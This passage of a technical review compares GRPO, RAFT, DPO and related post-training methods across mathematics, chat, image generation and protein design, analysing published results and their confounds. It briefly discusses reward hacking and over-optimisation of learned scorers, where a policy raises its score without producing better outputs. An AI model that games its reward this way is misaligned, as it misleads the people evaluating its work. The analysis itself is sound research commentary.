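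Group size is a weaker explanation. The two studies used groups of 4 and 16 samples, and larger groups help GRPO because they less often provide no training signal. However, GRPO also ended well ahead in the grammar experiment described below, which used groups of 4.

The size of GRPO's lead depends on the version of RAFT. At 14B, the lead would have been 29 points if Venkatkrishna and colleagues had kept every correct answer instead of at most five. They chose the limit of five by its performance on the test sets, which if anything favours RAFT.

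A third study, *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), makes the roles of filtering and tuning easier to judge. It compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a common name for RAFT's recipe, on counting problems whose answer is a single whole number. Both methods trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same sets of about 100 prompts. Chaudhry registered the main predictions before training and gave rejection sampling 27 tuning runs, while GRPO used a published recipe without any search. GRPO still scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher on every set of prompts, so a large gap can occur even when RAFT isn't badly tuned.

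Chaudhry also tried rejection sampling with the filter that GRPO applies automatically, training only on the 73 prompts that the untrained model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Evaluating the same model on another machine changes accuracy by about as much, so the filter may have done no harm, but it didn't help. The filter also suits GRPO better than rejection sampling. It removed 20 hard problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, but rejection sampling drew 192 answers to each problem, and at least 15 of those 20 had a correct answer to learn from.

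But this experiment doesn't separate the effect of using failed samples from the effect of using fresher data. Rejection sampling drew all its answers from the untrained model, while GRPO resampled 300 times. Sampling in three rounds instead of one closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The other 7.7 could come from the failed samples or from GRPO's much fresher data. Single-round rejection sampling barely changed accuracy when the model took its most likely token at each step. It raised accuracy on randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but a GRPO run that rewarded any complete answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. Much of the gain from rejection sampling may therefore have come from the model learning to finish and state an answer.

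Tuning could still explain some of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues say they tuned every method fully. Venkatkrishna and colleagues gave GRPO several later refinements, including DAPO's loss and a KL penalty with a reference model reset every 100 steps. They ran RAFT with different code, a different learning rate and no KL penalty. Their experiment fairly compares a modern GRPO recipe with a simple RAFT recipe, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on failed samples.

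The disagreement may also matter less in practice than it appears to from the scores. In a further test, each trained judge picked one of 16 programs for each of 1,055 programming problems. At 14B, GRPO's picks solved 24.8% of the problems, DPO's 23.8% and RAFT's 23.3%, while random picks solved 15.6% and perfect picks would have solved 26.2%. With the best judge only 1.4 points below a perfect one, GRPO's 13-point lead over RAFT shrank to 1.5 points.

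### An experiment where every step can be checked

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed a task in which far fewer things differ. They trained a small network from scratch on strings of letters and a set of rules for rewriting them. During reward training, the policy had to shrink a string to a single target letter, writing out each step. The checker tested the format and the final letter, but not whether each step followed the rules.

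The policy has only 256 tokens, too few to solve many problems by applying one rule at a time, so it needs shortcuts. For example, if the rules turn ae into c and bc into a, going straight from bae to a is a valid shortcut. A policy can also write a step that no combination of rules allows and still happen to end on the right letter. Because the grammar is known, a program can classify every step as valid or invalid.

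Rejection sampling and GRPO used the same prompts, batch size and KL penalty, with four fresh samples per prompt. The only differences were that rejection sampling discarded failed samples and used a supervised update. As in the mathematics experiments, rejection sampling improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and ended well ahead, especially on the hardest problems. The untrained model had solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The curves are averages over three runs.

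Rejection sampling produced plenty of new shortcuts, so it did not explore less than GRPO. But most of its shortcuts were invalid, whereas GRPO increasingly used valid ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's comparison within each group, which makes a type of step more likely if it is more frequent among the group's successes than among its failures. Rejection sampling trains only on the successes, so it reinforces their invalid steps along with the useful ones.

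Rejection sampling also discourages an invalid shortcut that is more common in failures than in successes. Suppose half the outputs succeed, and the shortcut appears in 40% of the successes and 80% of the failures, or 60% of all outputs. A policy that imitated the successes perfectly would use it only 40% of the time. Since both methods also have the same average update direction on fresh samples, GRPO's advantage must come from how they behave with few samples and many larger steps. For example, if only one output in a group of four succeeds, rejection sampling drops the three failures, so its data for that prompt has no record that they contained the same shortcut.

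This design rules out differences in prompts, group size and sample age, which makes it the best evidence that the update itself can produce a large gap. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from discarding failures and how much from the supervised loss, which also lacks clipping and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The paper's second experiment, on simplifying logic circuits with a 4-billion-parameter language model, has no rejection-sampling run, so it doesn't show whether the gap also appears in ordinary language models.

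### Removing parts of GRPO

A cleaner way to test the value of failed samples is to set GRPO's negative advantages to zero and change nothing else. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, training three small models on 1,800 school-level word problems with eight samples per problem. They also tested RAFT; RGRA, their name for GRPO without importance ratios and clipping; and a version that multiplies log-probability gradients by the raw rewards. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five English mathematics benchmarks.

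| | Qwen, 0.5B | Qwen, 1.5B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| Raw rewards, no baseline | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

(The paper prints 13.4 as the untrained Llama model's average, but its five scores average 17.2.)

Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable, and the results from their smallest model strongly support this. Under both RAFT and positive-only GRPO, that model's replies shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps. RAFT's listed settings don't include a KL penalty, but positive-only GRPO kept one, so the lack of a penalty can't be the only cause. The team calls the collapse reward hacking, but the reward fell along with the length, so the policy was getting worse rather than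 exploiting the checker.

The result is much weaker in the two larger models, where removing the negative advantages lowered the scores by 1.6 and 0.3 points, and each benchmark score comes from a single run. The version with raw rewards also counts against the broad conclusion. It never penalizes an output either, because all its rewards are zero or positive, but it improved the 0.5B model by 2.8 points. Positive-only training can therefore fail badly in a small model, but it doesn't always.

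The reward may have contributed to the collapse. It gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for following the required format. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, RAFT picks one with the right format, which can be very short, and trains on it at full weight. With a reward of only 0 or 1, RAFT would normally have skipped the problem.

RGRA's good results suggest that clipping isn't needed for short training runs on small models. This would be expected if the trainer made only one update per batch. The experiment provides little evidence about runs that reuse each batch several times. Xiong and colleagues found that importance ratios without clipping did harm in such runs.

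### When failed samples help

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems using only wrong answers, and often matched or beat GRPO. They measured the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for k up to 256. Training only on wrong answers raised this chance above the starting model's at every k. Training only on correct answers raised it for a single attempt but lowered it for large k, because the outputs had become less varied.

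This can work because lowering one answer's probability raises that of others, mostly those that were already likely. In a strong model these include the right answer, but a weak model may just move to another wrong one. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found this pattern in comparing mathematics with logic puzzles. When a model was already strong in the domain, training on successes alone and on failures alone both worked. On logic puzzles that the models were poor at, training on successes was consistently better.

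The formula q/(1 − q) predicts the same pattern. At a success rate of 50%, an average wrong answer gives as much information about the right direction as an average correct one. At 5%, it gives 1/19 as much. Failures should therefore be more useful on problems the policy usually solves than on those it rarely solves. This fits the harm from all-wrong groups in Xiong and colleagues' Reinforce runs and RAFT's trouble with easy lists in the 14B judge. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that groups carry the most information when half of their outputs succeed, because this gives the most success–failure pairs.

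A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may contain a bug that no test covers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for learning only from failures when passes are unreliable in this way, since rewarding every accepted output would also reward undetected mistakes. The main weakness of this approach, which the paper acknowledges in its limitations, is that training on failures specifies what to avoid but not which outputs to make more likely instead.

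Learning from failures doesn't require a policy gradient. *NFT* (2025) does it with a supervised loss, by splitting the sampling policy into the distribution of its correct answers, p⁺, and that of its wrong answers, p⁻:

q · p⁺ + (1 − q) · p⁻ = p_old

Training fits a model of p⁺ to correct answers in the usual way. For wrong answers, it solves the equation for p⁻ and maximises the resulting expression, ( p_old − q · p⁺ ) / ( 1 − q ), which lowers p⁺ on those answers. Suppose q is 0.5 and the sampling policy gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.2. If p⁺ is also 0.2 for that answer, the implied p⁻ is 0.2 as well. Lowering p⁺ to zero raises the implied p⁻ to 0.4, the most this expression can reach for that answer. Adding such a loss to the grammar experiment would show whether rejection sampling fell behind because it discarded failures or because its update was supervised.

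## Experiments with learned scorers

With an exact checker, the training reward is also a good measure of success. A learned scorer is less reliable, because a policy can raise its score without producing better outputs. Researchers therefore usually also evaluate the trained models with a different language model that compares replies, or with a benchmark that has its own measuring tools. These evaluators have their own biases, and two of them can rank the same models differently.

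### An early comparison under one reward model

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared RAFT, DPO, PPO and several simpler policy-gradient methods on summarising posts and on dialogue. It did not test GRPO, but its best method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), is closely related. RLOO scores each output against the average reward of the other outputs in its group. As shown earlier, using this baseline instead of GRPO's group mean changes the advantages only by a constant factor, so RLOO is in effect GRPO without clipping or division by the standard deviation.

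The table shows how often (%) GPT-4 preferred each model's reply to a reference reply from the dataset, on 1,000 test prompts.

| | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, K = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, K = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, K = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, K = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, one sample | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
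| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

With 1,000 prompts, a gap of less than about four points could be due to chance. Several of the gaps between RLOO and RAFT are smaller than that, but RLOO was ahead in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.3 points at K = 2 and 2.4 points at K = 4. RLOO with two samples also did about as well as or better than RAFT with four. This is useful when generating samples takes a lot of compute, and it fits the idea that RAFT wastes information by discarding the losing outputs.

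DPO's results are much harder to interpret. All the other methods sampled their own outputs and had the reward model score them, while DPO trained offline on the human preference pairs in the dataset. Its training data therefore differed in who wrote the outputs, who judged them and how old they were. Reply length also complicates the comparison, because judges like GPT-4 tend to favour longer replies. In the Llama dialogue runs, replies averaged 104 tokens under DPO, about 61 under RLOO and 17 under PPO. PPO's very short replies suggest its run went wrong, so its 32% is probably not the best PPO can do.

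### Noisy rewards

Ahmadian and colleagues also added random noise to the reward model's scores, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. The noise lowered the reward that both RLOO and RAFT achieved, but RAFT lost considerably more at standard deviations of 3 and 5.

To see why, suppose a group has two outputs whose true scores differ by one point, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3. RAFT trains on the better output in 59% of such groups and on the worse one in the other 41%, because the noise reverses their order. Its net push towards the better output is therefore only about a fifth of what it would be without noise. RLOO's weights are proportional to the noisy gap between the scores. Since the errors average zero, its average push stays the same, although individual updates become much noisier.

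This robustness doesn't fully extend to standard GRPO, which at K = 2 also responds only to the order of the scores, or to DPO on scorer-labelled pairs. The result is therefore better evidence for Dr. GRPO than for GRPO.

Dong and colleagues found that noise hardly affected RAFT at K = 32. The two results are compatible, because the output with the highest noisy score among 32 is usually well above average even when it isn't the best. The noise may also have been smaller relative to the real differences in reward.

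RAFT had a similar problem with a strong KL penalty. With K = 2 and β at 0.25 or more, it reached a lower reward than RLOO and also moved further from the reference model. RAFT uses the penalty only to choose the winner, which then gets a weight of 1 even if the adjusted scores are almost equal, whereas RLOO makes almost no update in that case.

### How much of DPO's deficit comes from stale samples

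Lanchantin and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO trained on samples of different ages, a comparison the 2024 study lacked. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For chat, they used 1,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B. For mathematics, they used about 260,000 problems and an exact checker. Their version of GRPO made one update per batch and omitted the divisions by length and standard deviation, so it was close to Dr. GRPO.

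The chat results below are scores on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, another set of requests that a judge model grades. (The paper's own table has two column headings the wrong way round, as a later table in the paper shows. The order here is the right one.)

| Chat | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
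| Before training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The mathematics results are average accuracies (%) over 50 attempts per problem.

| Mathematics | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
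|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

In the usual comparison of offline DPO with online GRPO, GRPO scores higher on all seven measures, by 2.4 to 22 points. But when DPO also trains on fresh samples, it beats GRPO on five of the seven and closes 85% of the gap on AMC23 and 76% on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. In this experiment, nearly all of the usual gap comes from the age of the samples rather than the loss function.

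The chat runs support this conclusion better than the mathematics runs do, because in the mathematics runs only the semi-online and online versions of DPO reset the reference model. Some of the five-point gain on Math500 may therefore come from the reset.

The offline chat run was also handicapped by a lack of variety in its data. At 32 prompts per update, 1,500 updates amount to 48 passes through 1,000 prompts. An online run gets new replies on each pass, but an offline run reuses the same 1,000 pairs. A larger offline dataset might have closed some of the gap without resampling. The experiment doesn't separate the harm of using old samples from the harm of repeating them.

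Neither online DPO nor GRPO is clearly better. Their mathematics scores differ by less than the margin of error. On chat, online DPO leads on AlpacaEval with both judges, but on Arena-Hard it leads by 5.1 points with one judge and trails by 3.9 with the other. The published error margins cover only the test itself, not variation between training runs. Adding the GRPO loss to GroupDPO, the team's all-pairs version of DPO, did not substantially change the reward.

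Settings within a method mattered about as much as the choice of method. GRPO scored 55.7 on Math500 with four outputs per problem, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve. DPO training often diverged suddenly. Raising a small constant in the Adam optimiser, so that it didn't take full-sized steps when gradients were tiny, made this less common.

### Training on chat and mathematics together

Training with the chat scorer improved replies to ordinary requests but worsened performance on mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this only with online DPO. AlpacaEval scores here use GPT-4o as judge.

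| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Mixing the two kinds of prompt kept almost all the gain on mathematics and slightly improved chat. Training on chat last erased everything the policy had gained in mathematics. The paper suggests that an exact checker also helps with chat, because the chat benchmarks contain some mathematics and programming questions. The run that went from chat to mathematics supports this, since its AlpacaEval score rose by 9 points without any more chat training. The other two combined runs are weaker evidence, because they used 50,000 or 100,000 chat prompts, compared with 1,000 in the chat-only run.

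### Offline DPO ahead of GRPO on images

Offline DPO has beaten online GRPO at image generation. In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro with each method. Janus-Pro generates an image as a series of tokens, so both losses apply unchanged. Both methods used the same 5,600 prompts, the same scorers and four images per prompt. DPO trained on the best and worst of four images the model had generated before fine-tuning, while GRPO sampled new images during training. With the HPS scorer, each method took about three hours on eight GPUs.

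The training prompts came from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of detailed descriptions with several objects. The team tested the models on that benchmark and on GenEval, whose prompts are short and begin with "a photo of".

| Scorer used in training | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
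| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned judge model | 53.1 | 55.1 | not given | not given |
| The benchmark's own tools | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

DPO did better on the familiar kind of prompt with every scorer, by 2.0 to 7.8 points. Its lead was largest when T2I-CompBench's own tools were the scorer. In that case, the test measures the same thing as the training reward, so the result shows how well each method raised the reward but is not an independent check of quality.

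GRPO did better on GenEval with all four scorers tested, but only by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Averages on this benchmark can be noisy. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) tested one untrained image model on it with three random seeds and got scores of 59.6, 60.7 and 63.3, although the same model's scores varied by only 0.4 points after training.

The scores for separate skills are more informative. With all four scorers, GRPO scored 6 to 19 points higher than DPO on counting objects and 4 to 12 points higher on placing them correctly. DPO scored 3 to 10 points higher on giving each object the right colour, but with three of the scorers it made counting worse than in the untrained model. GRPO therefore didn't generalise better on every skill, but it preserved some that DPO made worse.

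The pattern could also arise if DPO moved the policy further from its starting point, which would bring more gain on the trained prompts and more damage elsewhere. Tong and colleagues matched the two methods on computing time, but that doesn't ensure that both moved the policy equally far. Comparing them at equal KL divergence, as Rafailov and colleagues did for film reviews, would show whether DPO's update is better or only larger.

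### Changing the scorer

UnifiedReward, a language model that can judge images, gave the best GenEval results under both methods. It did better than HPS and ImageReward, which were trained more directly on people's rankings of images. When Tong and colleagues used the three scorers to pick the best of four images without any training, GenEval scores were 82.1 with HPS, 82.4 with ImageReward and 84.5 with UnifiedReward, the same order as after training. They conclude that a scorer that judges unfamiliar prompts well also helps the trained policy to generalise. This is plausible, but they tested only three scorers, and HPS and ImageReward differed by only 0.1 points under GRPO.

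Picking the best of four images also beat every trained model that used the same scorer. A developer who can generate four images and make a scoring call for each request would have gotten better results on these short prompts without training.

The results don't show that either DPO or GRPO is generally more sensitive to the choice of scorer. DPO's scores varied more on GenEval, with a range of 2.7 points against 1.8 for GRPO, but GRPO's varied more on T2I-CompBench, with a range of 5.1 points against 3.9 for DPO. The paper describes DPO as more sensitive because of the GenEval result.

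### More images, more prompts or more rounds

Tong and colleagues then kept HPS as the scorer and tried three ways of increasing the training: sampling more images per prompt, having GPT-4o write new prompts of the same kinds, and repeating the training with the reference model reset each time. For DPO, each repeated round also used newly sampled pairs.

| | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
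|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| 8 images per prompt | 51.1 | 55.2 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| 16 images per prompt | 52.0 | 52.9 | 78.5 | 75.3 |
| Twice as many prompts | 50.7 | 54.1 | 80.3 | 78.9 |
| Three times as many prompts | 51.1 | 54.3 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Three repeated rounds | 51.5 | 55.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 |

(For DPO with 8 images, the paper prints 55.17 as the GenEval average, which repeats the T2I-CompBench score. The six skill scores average 79.2.)

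On the kind of prompt used in training, GRPO improved steadily with more images per prompt, as expected from a better baseline. DPO improved with 8 images but was worse on both tests with 16. This fits what Xiao and colleagues found in language models when they paired the best response with the worst.

More varied prompts improved DPO's results on both tests. DPO overtook GRPO on GenEval when trained on three times as many prompts, so GRPO's small lead there depends on the size of the dataset. Offline DPO can learn only from the pairs in its dataset, and a wider range of prompts partly compensates for that limit.

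Resampling did little for DPO here. Three rounds of new pairs raised its T2I-CompBench score by 1.4 points, while fresh samples raised AlpacaEval scores by 23 to 30 points in the chat experiment. Training length may explain part of the difference. Old samples do less harm when a policy trains on them only briefly, and the offline chat run went through its prompts dozens of times.

### Longer image runs

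Online DPO can also start well and then deteriorate. *dFlowGRPO* used DPO and GRPO to train FUDOKI, an image model that revises all its tokens over several denoising steps, on PickScore. DPO used the images with the highest and lowest scores, and neither method had a KL penalty towards the starting model. DPO's reward rose faster at first, but it fell steadily after 700 updates, and GRPO overtook it. The first 100 updates took 0.84 hours with DPO and 1.28 with GRPO, so DPO's early lead was larger when measured by training time than by number of updates.

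The training score itself fell, so DPO failed to optimise the scorer rather than exploiting it. The set-up may be more responsible than DPO's loss. The DPO runs used the sampling policy as the reference model, so nothing tied the policy to its starting point. The team also took β from earlier work on a different model, but tried three values for GRPO's clipping limits.

A value of β that is safe for DPO on one model can ruin another. In the image runs of Liu and colleagues, too small a value could make DPO collapse. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) saw the same in speech in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, where they trained a model, without a scorer, to prefer real recordings to its own output. A speech recogniser got 3.9% of the words wrong before training, 4.6% after DPO with β = 0.1, and 29.8% after DPO with β = 0.01. Lanchantin and colleagues used 0.01 for all their chat runs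 without such a collapse.

### RAFT with low-quality samples

In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared an online form of RAFT with online DPO on two image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. For each prompt, they generated eight images and ordered them by average rank across five learned scorers. RAFT trained on the best image and DPO on the best and worst. The table shows how often (%) each trained model's image scored higher than the untrained model's, averaged over the five scorers.

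| Test prompts | SD 1.5, RAFT | SD 1.5, DPO | SDXL, RAFT | SDXL, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 50.9 | 74.8 | 43.1 | 74.2 |
| Parti-Prompts | 50.7 | 71.1 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
| HPSV2 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 37.6 | 75.2 |

RAFT barely changed the smaller model and made the larger one worse. Hu and colleagues say the likely reason is low sample quality. To save time, they generated the training images with only 10 denoising steps, which often gave poor results. RAFT trains the policy to imitate such images, including any flaws they all share, while DPO compares two images, so flaws that both share largely cancel in its update.

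The experiment is therefore a weak test of how RAFT performs with good samples. In addition, the same five scorers ranked the training images and graded the final models. The experiment does show a practical difference between the methods. A developer can save computing time by training DPO or GRPO on rough drafts, as Liu and colleagues did with GRPO, but RAFT needs samples worth copying.

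## Experiments with physical scorers and limited scorer calls

### Designing a sequence for a protein shape

Wang and colleagues compared DPO, RAFT and GRPO on their protein-design task, which is to generate a chain of amino acids that folds into a given shape. They started from InstructPLM, a 6.6-billion-parameter language model that takes a description of the protein's backbone (the path of the chain through space) and generates the sequence one amino acid at a time. Each amino acid is a token, so all three losses apply as they do to text. They trained separate models for short proteins (up to 150 amino acids) and longer ones (150 to 300), and tested them on proteins with little sequence similarity to the training set.

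The reward has two parts. For the first, ESMFold predicts the structure of a designed sequence, and another program compares the prediction with the target shape. It returns a TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match and usually above 0.5 for two proteins with the same overall fold. The second part estimates how much more stable the design is than the natural protein with that shape:

energy change = −kT · [ log( p(y|x) / p(y) ) − log( p(y_nat|x) / p(y_nat) ) ]

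Here x is the backbone, y is the design and y_nat is the natural sequence. The probability p(y) comes from the same kind of network with the backbone hidden, and kT is 0.593 kcal/mol, the thermal energy at room temperature. A lower value means a more stable design. A sequence therefore scores well if its probability is much higher given this backbone than with the backbone hidden.

These likelihoods come from the sequence-design model itself, so the reward could make the policy assign higher probability to sequences it already rates as likely without making them more stable. The result needs to be checked with a different kind of tool.

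Before adding the two parts, the team rescales each one within the group of designs for the same backbone, so that the worst design gets 0 and the best gets 1. This can change the balance between them. Suppose 63 designs have TM-scores between 0.84 and 0.88 and one has a score of 0.38. After rescaling, the 63 designs all lie between 0.92 and 1, so stability largely decides their ranking. Without the low-scoring design, they would spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and structure would count as much as stability.

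By the paper's timings, the stability estimate takes 16 seconds for 64 designs of one short protein, compared with about an hour using FoldX. Running ESMFold takes another two and a half minutes.

### Success rates and separate checks

Wang and colleagues generated 64 designs for each test backbone and averaged the measurements. A backbone counts as a success if, on average, the designs' predicted structures are within 2 ångströms of the target and FoldX predicts the designs to be more stable than the natural protein. The second column of the table shows the results of the same test with AlphaFold3 in place of ESMFold. Diversity is the share of positions at which two designs for the same backbone differ.

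| | Success, short (%) | Same, with AlphaFold3 | Success, long (%) | FoldX energy change, short (kcal/mol) | Diversity, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.5 | 87.0 | 86.4 | −20.9 | 0.281 |
| DPO | 86.4 | 88.1 | 87.7 | −21.2 | 0.274 |
| Multi-round DPO | 86.9 | 88.7 | 88.1 | −21.4 | 0.266 |
| RAFT | 89.3 | 90.4 | 89.4 | −23.2 | 0.296 |
| GRPO | 90.1 | 91.6 | 91.2 | −24.9 | 0.306 |

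GRPO did best on every measure in the table, followed by RAFT. For short proteins, GRPO removed 37% of the starting model's failures, RAFT 31% and DPO 13%. Each figure is an average over ten training runs that varied very little, so the order isn't due to luck in training. But the published error margins don't account for the choice of test proteins, and that choice could matter for a gap as small as the 0.8 points between RAFT and GRPO.

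The separate checks rank the methods in the same order as the training scorers. This is some evidence against over-optimisation, since a policy that had only learned to exploit ESMFold's errors would probably have lost its lead under AlphaFold3. The two predictors are not fully independent, though, because both are neural networks trained on known protein structures.

FoldX is a more independent check than the fast estimate because it calculates energies from physical terms instead of a sequence model's likelihoods. Its predictions are hardly more accurate, though, correlating at 0.63 with laboratory measurements of the change in stability for 342 single mutations. The designs also differ from the natural sequences at more than 40% of positions, so accuracy on single mutations is weak evidence of how well either tool rates them.

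The stability half of the success test is also easy to pass, because a design only needs a lower folding energy than the average for natural short proteins, which FoldX puts at +27 kcal/mol. A positive value would mean that these proteins prefer to be unfolded, which is implausible because they have known folded structures. The average design was already 21 kcal/mol below that threshold before training, and after GRPO its energy was still slightly positive, at +2.2 kcal/mol.

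The success rate depends mostly on structure. On short proteins, GRPO reached 89.5% when trained on the TM-score alone and 90.1% when trained on both the TM-score and the stability estimate. Training on the stability estimate alone produced the best FoldX energies, but its success rate was 85.2%, less than one percentage point above the starting model.

Another analysis in the same paper casts doubt on the reported success rate. The team predicted the designs' structures with AlphaFold3 and measured their average distance from the target over the whole chain. For short proteins, the median was 4.5 ångströms before training and 2.65 after GRPO. By this measure, more than half of the backbones would fail the 2-ångström test that 91.6% passed in the table. The results may differ because the success measure covers only the parts of the two structures that line up well. GRPO improved the designs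 under both measures, but "90% success" probably overstates how often they succeed.

No laboratory made or tested any of the designs. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which experiments confirmed 30 to 40% of the single mutations that programs had predicted to be stabilising.

### What else differed between the protein runs

The RAFT and GRPO runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 and a term that encourages diversity, with a weight of 0.05. The appendix shows that both DPO runs used the same terms and weights, so DPO's lower scores don't come from a lack of regularisation. DPO may even have had too much, because its loss already compares the policy with a reference model and the added KL penalty pulls the policy back a second time. By every measure in the table, DPO ended close to the starting model, as one would expect if training had changed it too little.

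The methods differed much more in how they sampled. RAFT and GRPO drew 64 designs per backbone at a temperature of 0.8, while DPO drew 8 at a temperature of 0.1. If the model gives two amino acids probabilities of 60% and 40% at some position, it picks the likelier one 62% of the time at a temperature of 0.8 and 98% of the time at 0.1. DPO's pairs therefore came from a small set of similar sequences, and the preferred one was the best of only 8, whereas RAFT trained on the best of 64.

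RAFT and GRPO also needed eight times as many scorer calls per pass through the backbones. Wang and colleagues don't report total calls for any method, so the experiment can't show which method uses scorer calls most efficiently.

They also don't report DPO's learning rate. RAFT's was 3 × 10⁻⁵ and GRPO's was 1 × 10⁻⁶. The two losses scale their gradients differently, so using the same rate for both wouldn't necessarily have been fairer, but they don't report trying other rates. They did tune the KL and diversity weights. The next table shows how success on short proteins changed with the KL weight, with the diversity term always included.

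| KL weight | RAFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 | 86.4 |
| 0.005 | 88 | not tested |
| 0.01 | 89 | not tested |
| 0.04 | not tested | 89 |
| 0.1 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

Without the KL penalty, GRPO's success falls to DPO's level and RAFT is no worse than GRPO, so the penalty matters as much in this experiment as the switch from DPO to GRPO. Over-optimisation of the reward doesn't seem to explain the drop, because for short proteins, GRPO without the penalty scored worse on the test set by both of its training rewards, with the TM-score falling from 0.867 to 0.841. The penalty seems to have helped the policy generalise to new backbones, or kept training stable. Many projects with exact checkers drop the penalty, but this result is a reason to keep it when the scorer is a substitute for a physical calculation.

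The diversity results don't clearly support Wang and colleagues' claim that offline methods converge on a narrow range of designs while online training keeps exploring. Without the diversity term, GRPO had a diversity of 0.268, slightly below DPO's 0.274, while its success rate hardly changed. Multi-round DPO also fits their explanation poorly. It was semi-online, since it drew new pairs from the current policy in each round, yet its designs were even less varied than those of ordinary DPO. The low sampling temperature is a more likely cause, because it fills the training pairs with sequences the model already strongly prefers.

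The team encouraged diversity with a term that lowers the average similarity between the network's internal representations of the sequences in a batch. When they instead added diversity to the reward, success fell to 78.7%, well below the untrained model's rate. Bad designs often differ from the others in their group, so they can earn this reward.

### Giving DPO the size of the energy gap

DPO gained only two points in that experiment, but with many more pairs it improved a related model substantially. Meng trained ProGen2-XL, the language model inside InstructPLM, on 900,000 pairs to generate new proteins without a target shape. A structure predictor and Rosetta, a program that calculates protein energies, rated the candidate sequences. Many of the rejected sequences were "hard negatives", which had high confidence scores from the structure predictor but poor energies.

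In the table, a sequence counts as foldable if the predictor's confidence in its structure is above 70 out of 100. Lower energies are better.

| Training | Foldable (%) | Energy per amino acid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | −1.65 |
| Supervised, preferred sequences only | 71.5 | −2.25 |
| PPO | 79.2 | −2.48 |
| DPO | 83.6 | −2.65 |
| DPO weighted by energy gap | 92.8 | −3.05 |
| Same, weight proportional to the gap | 89.1 | not given |
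| Energy-gap weighting, random rejected sequences | 76.5 | not given |

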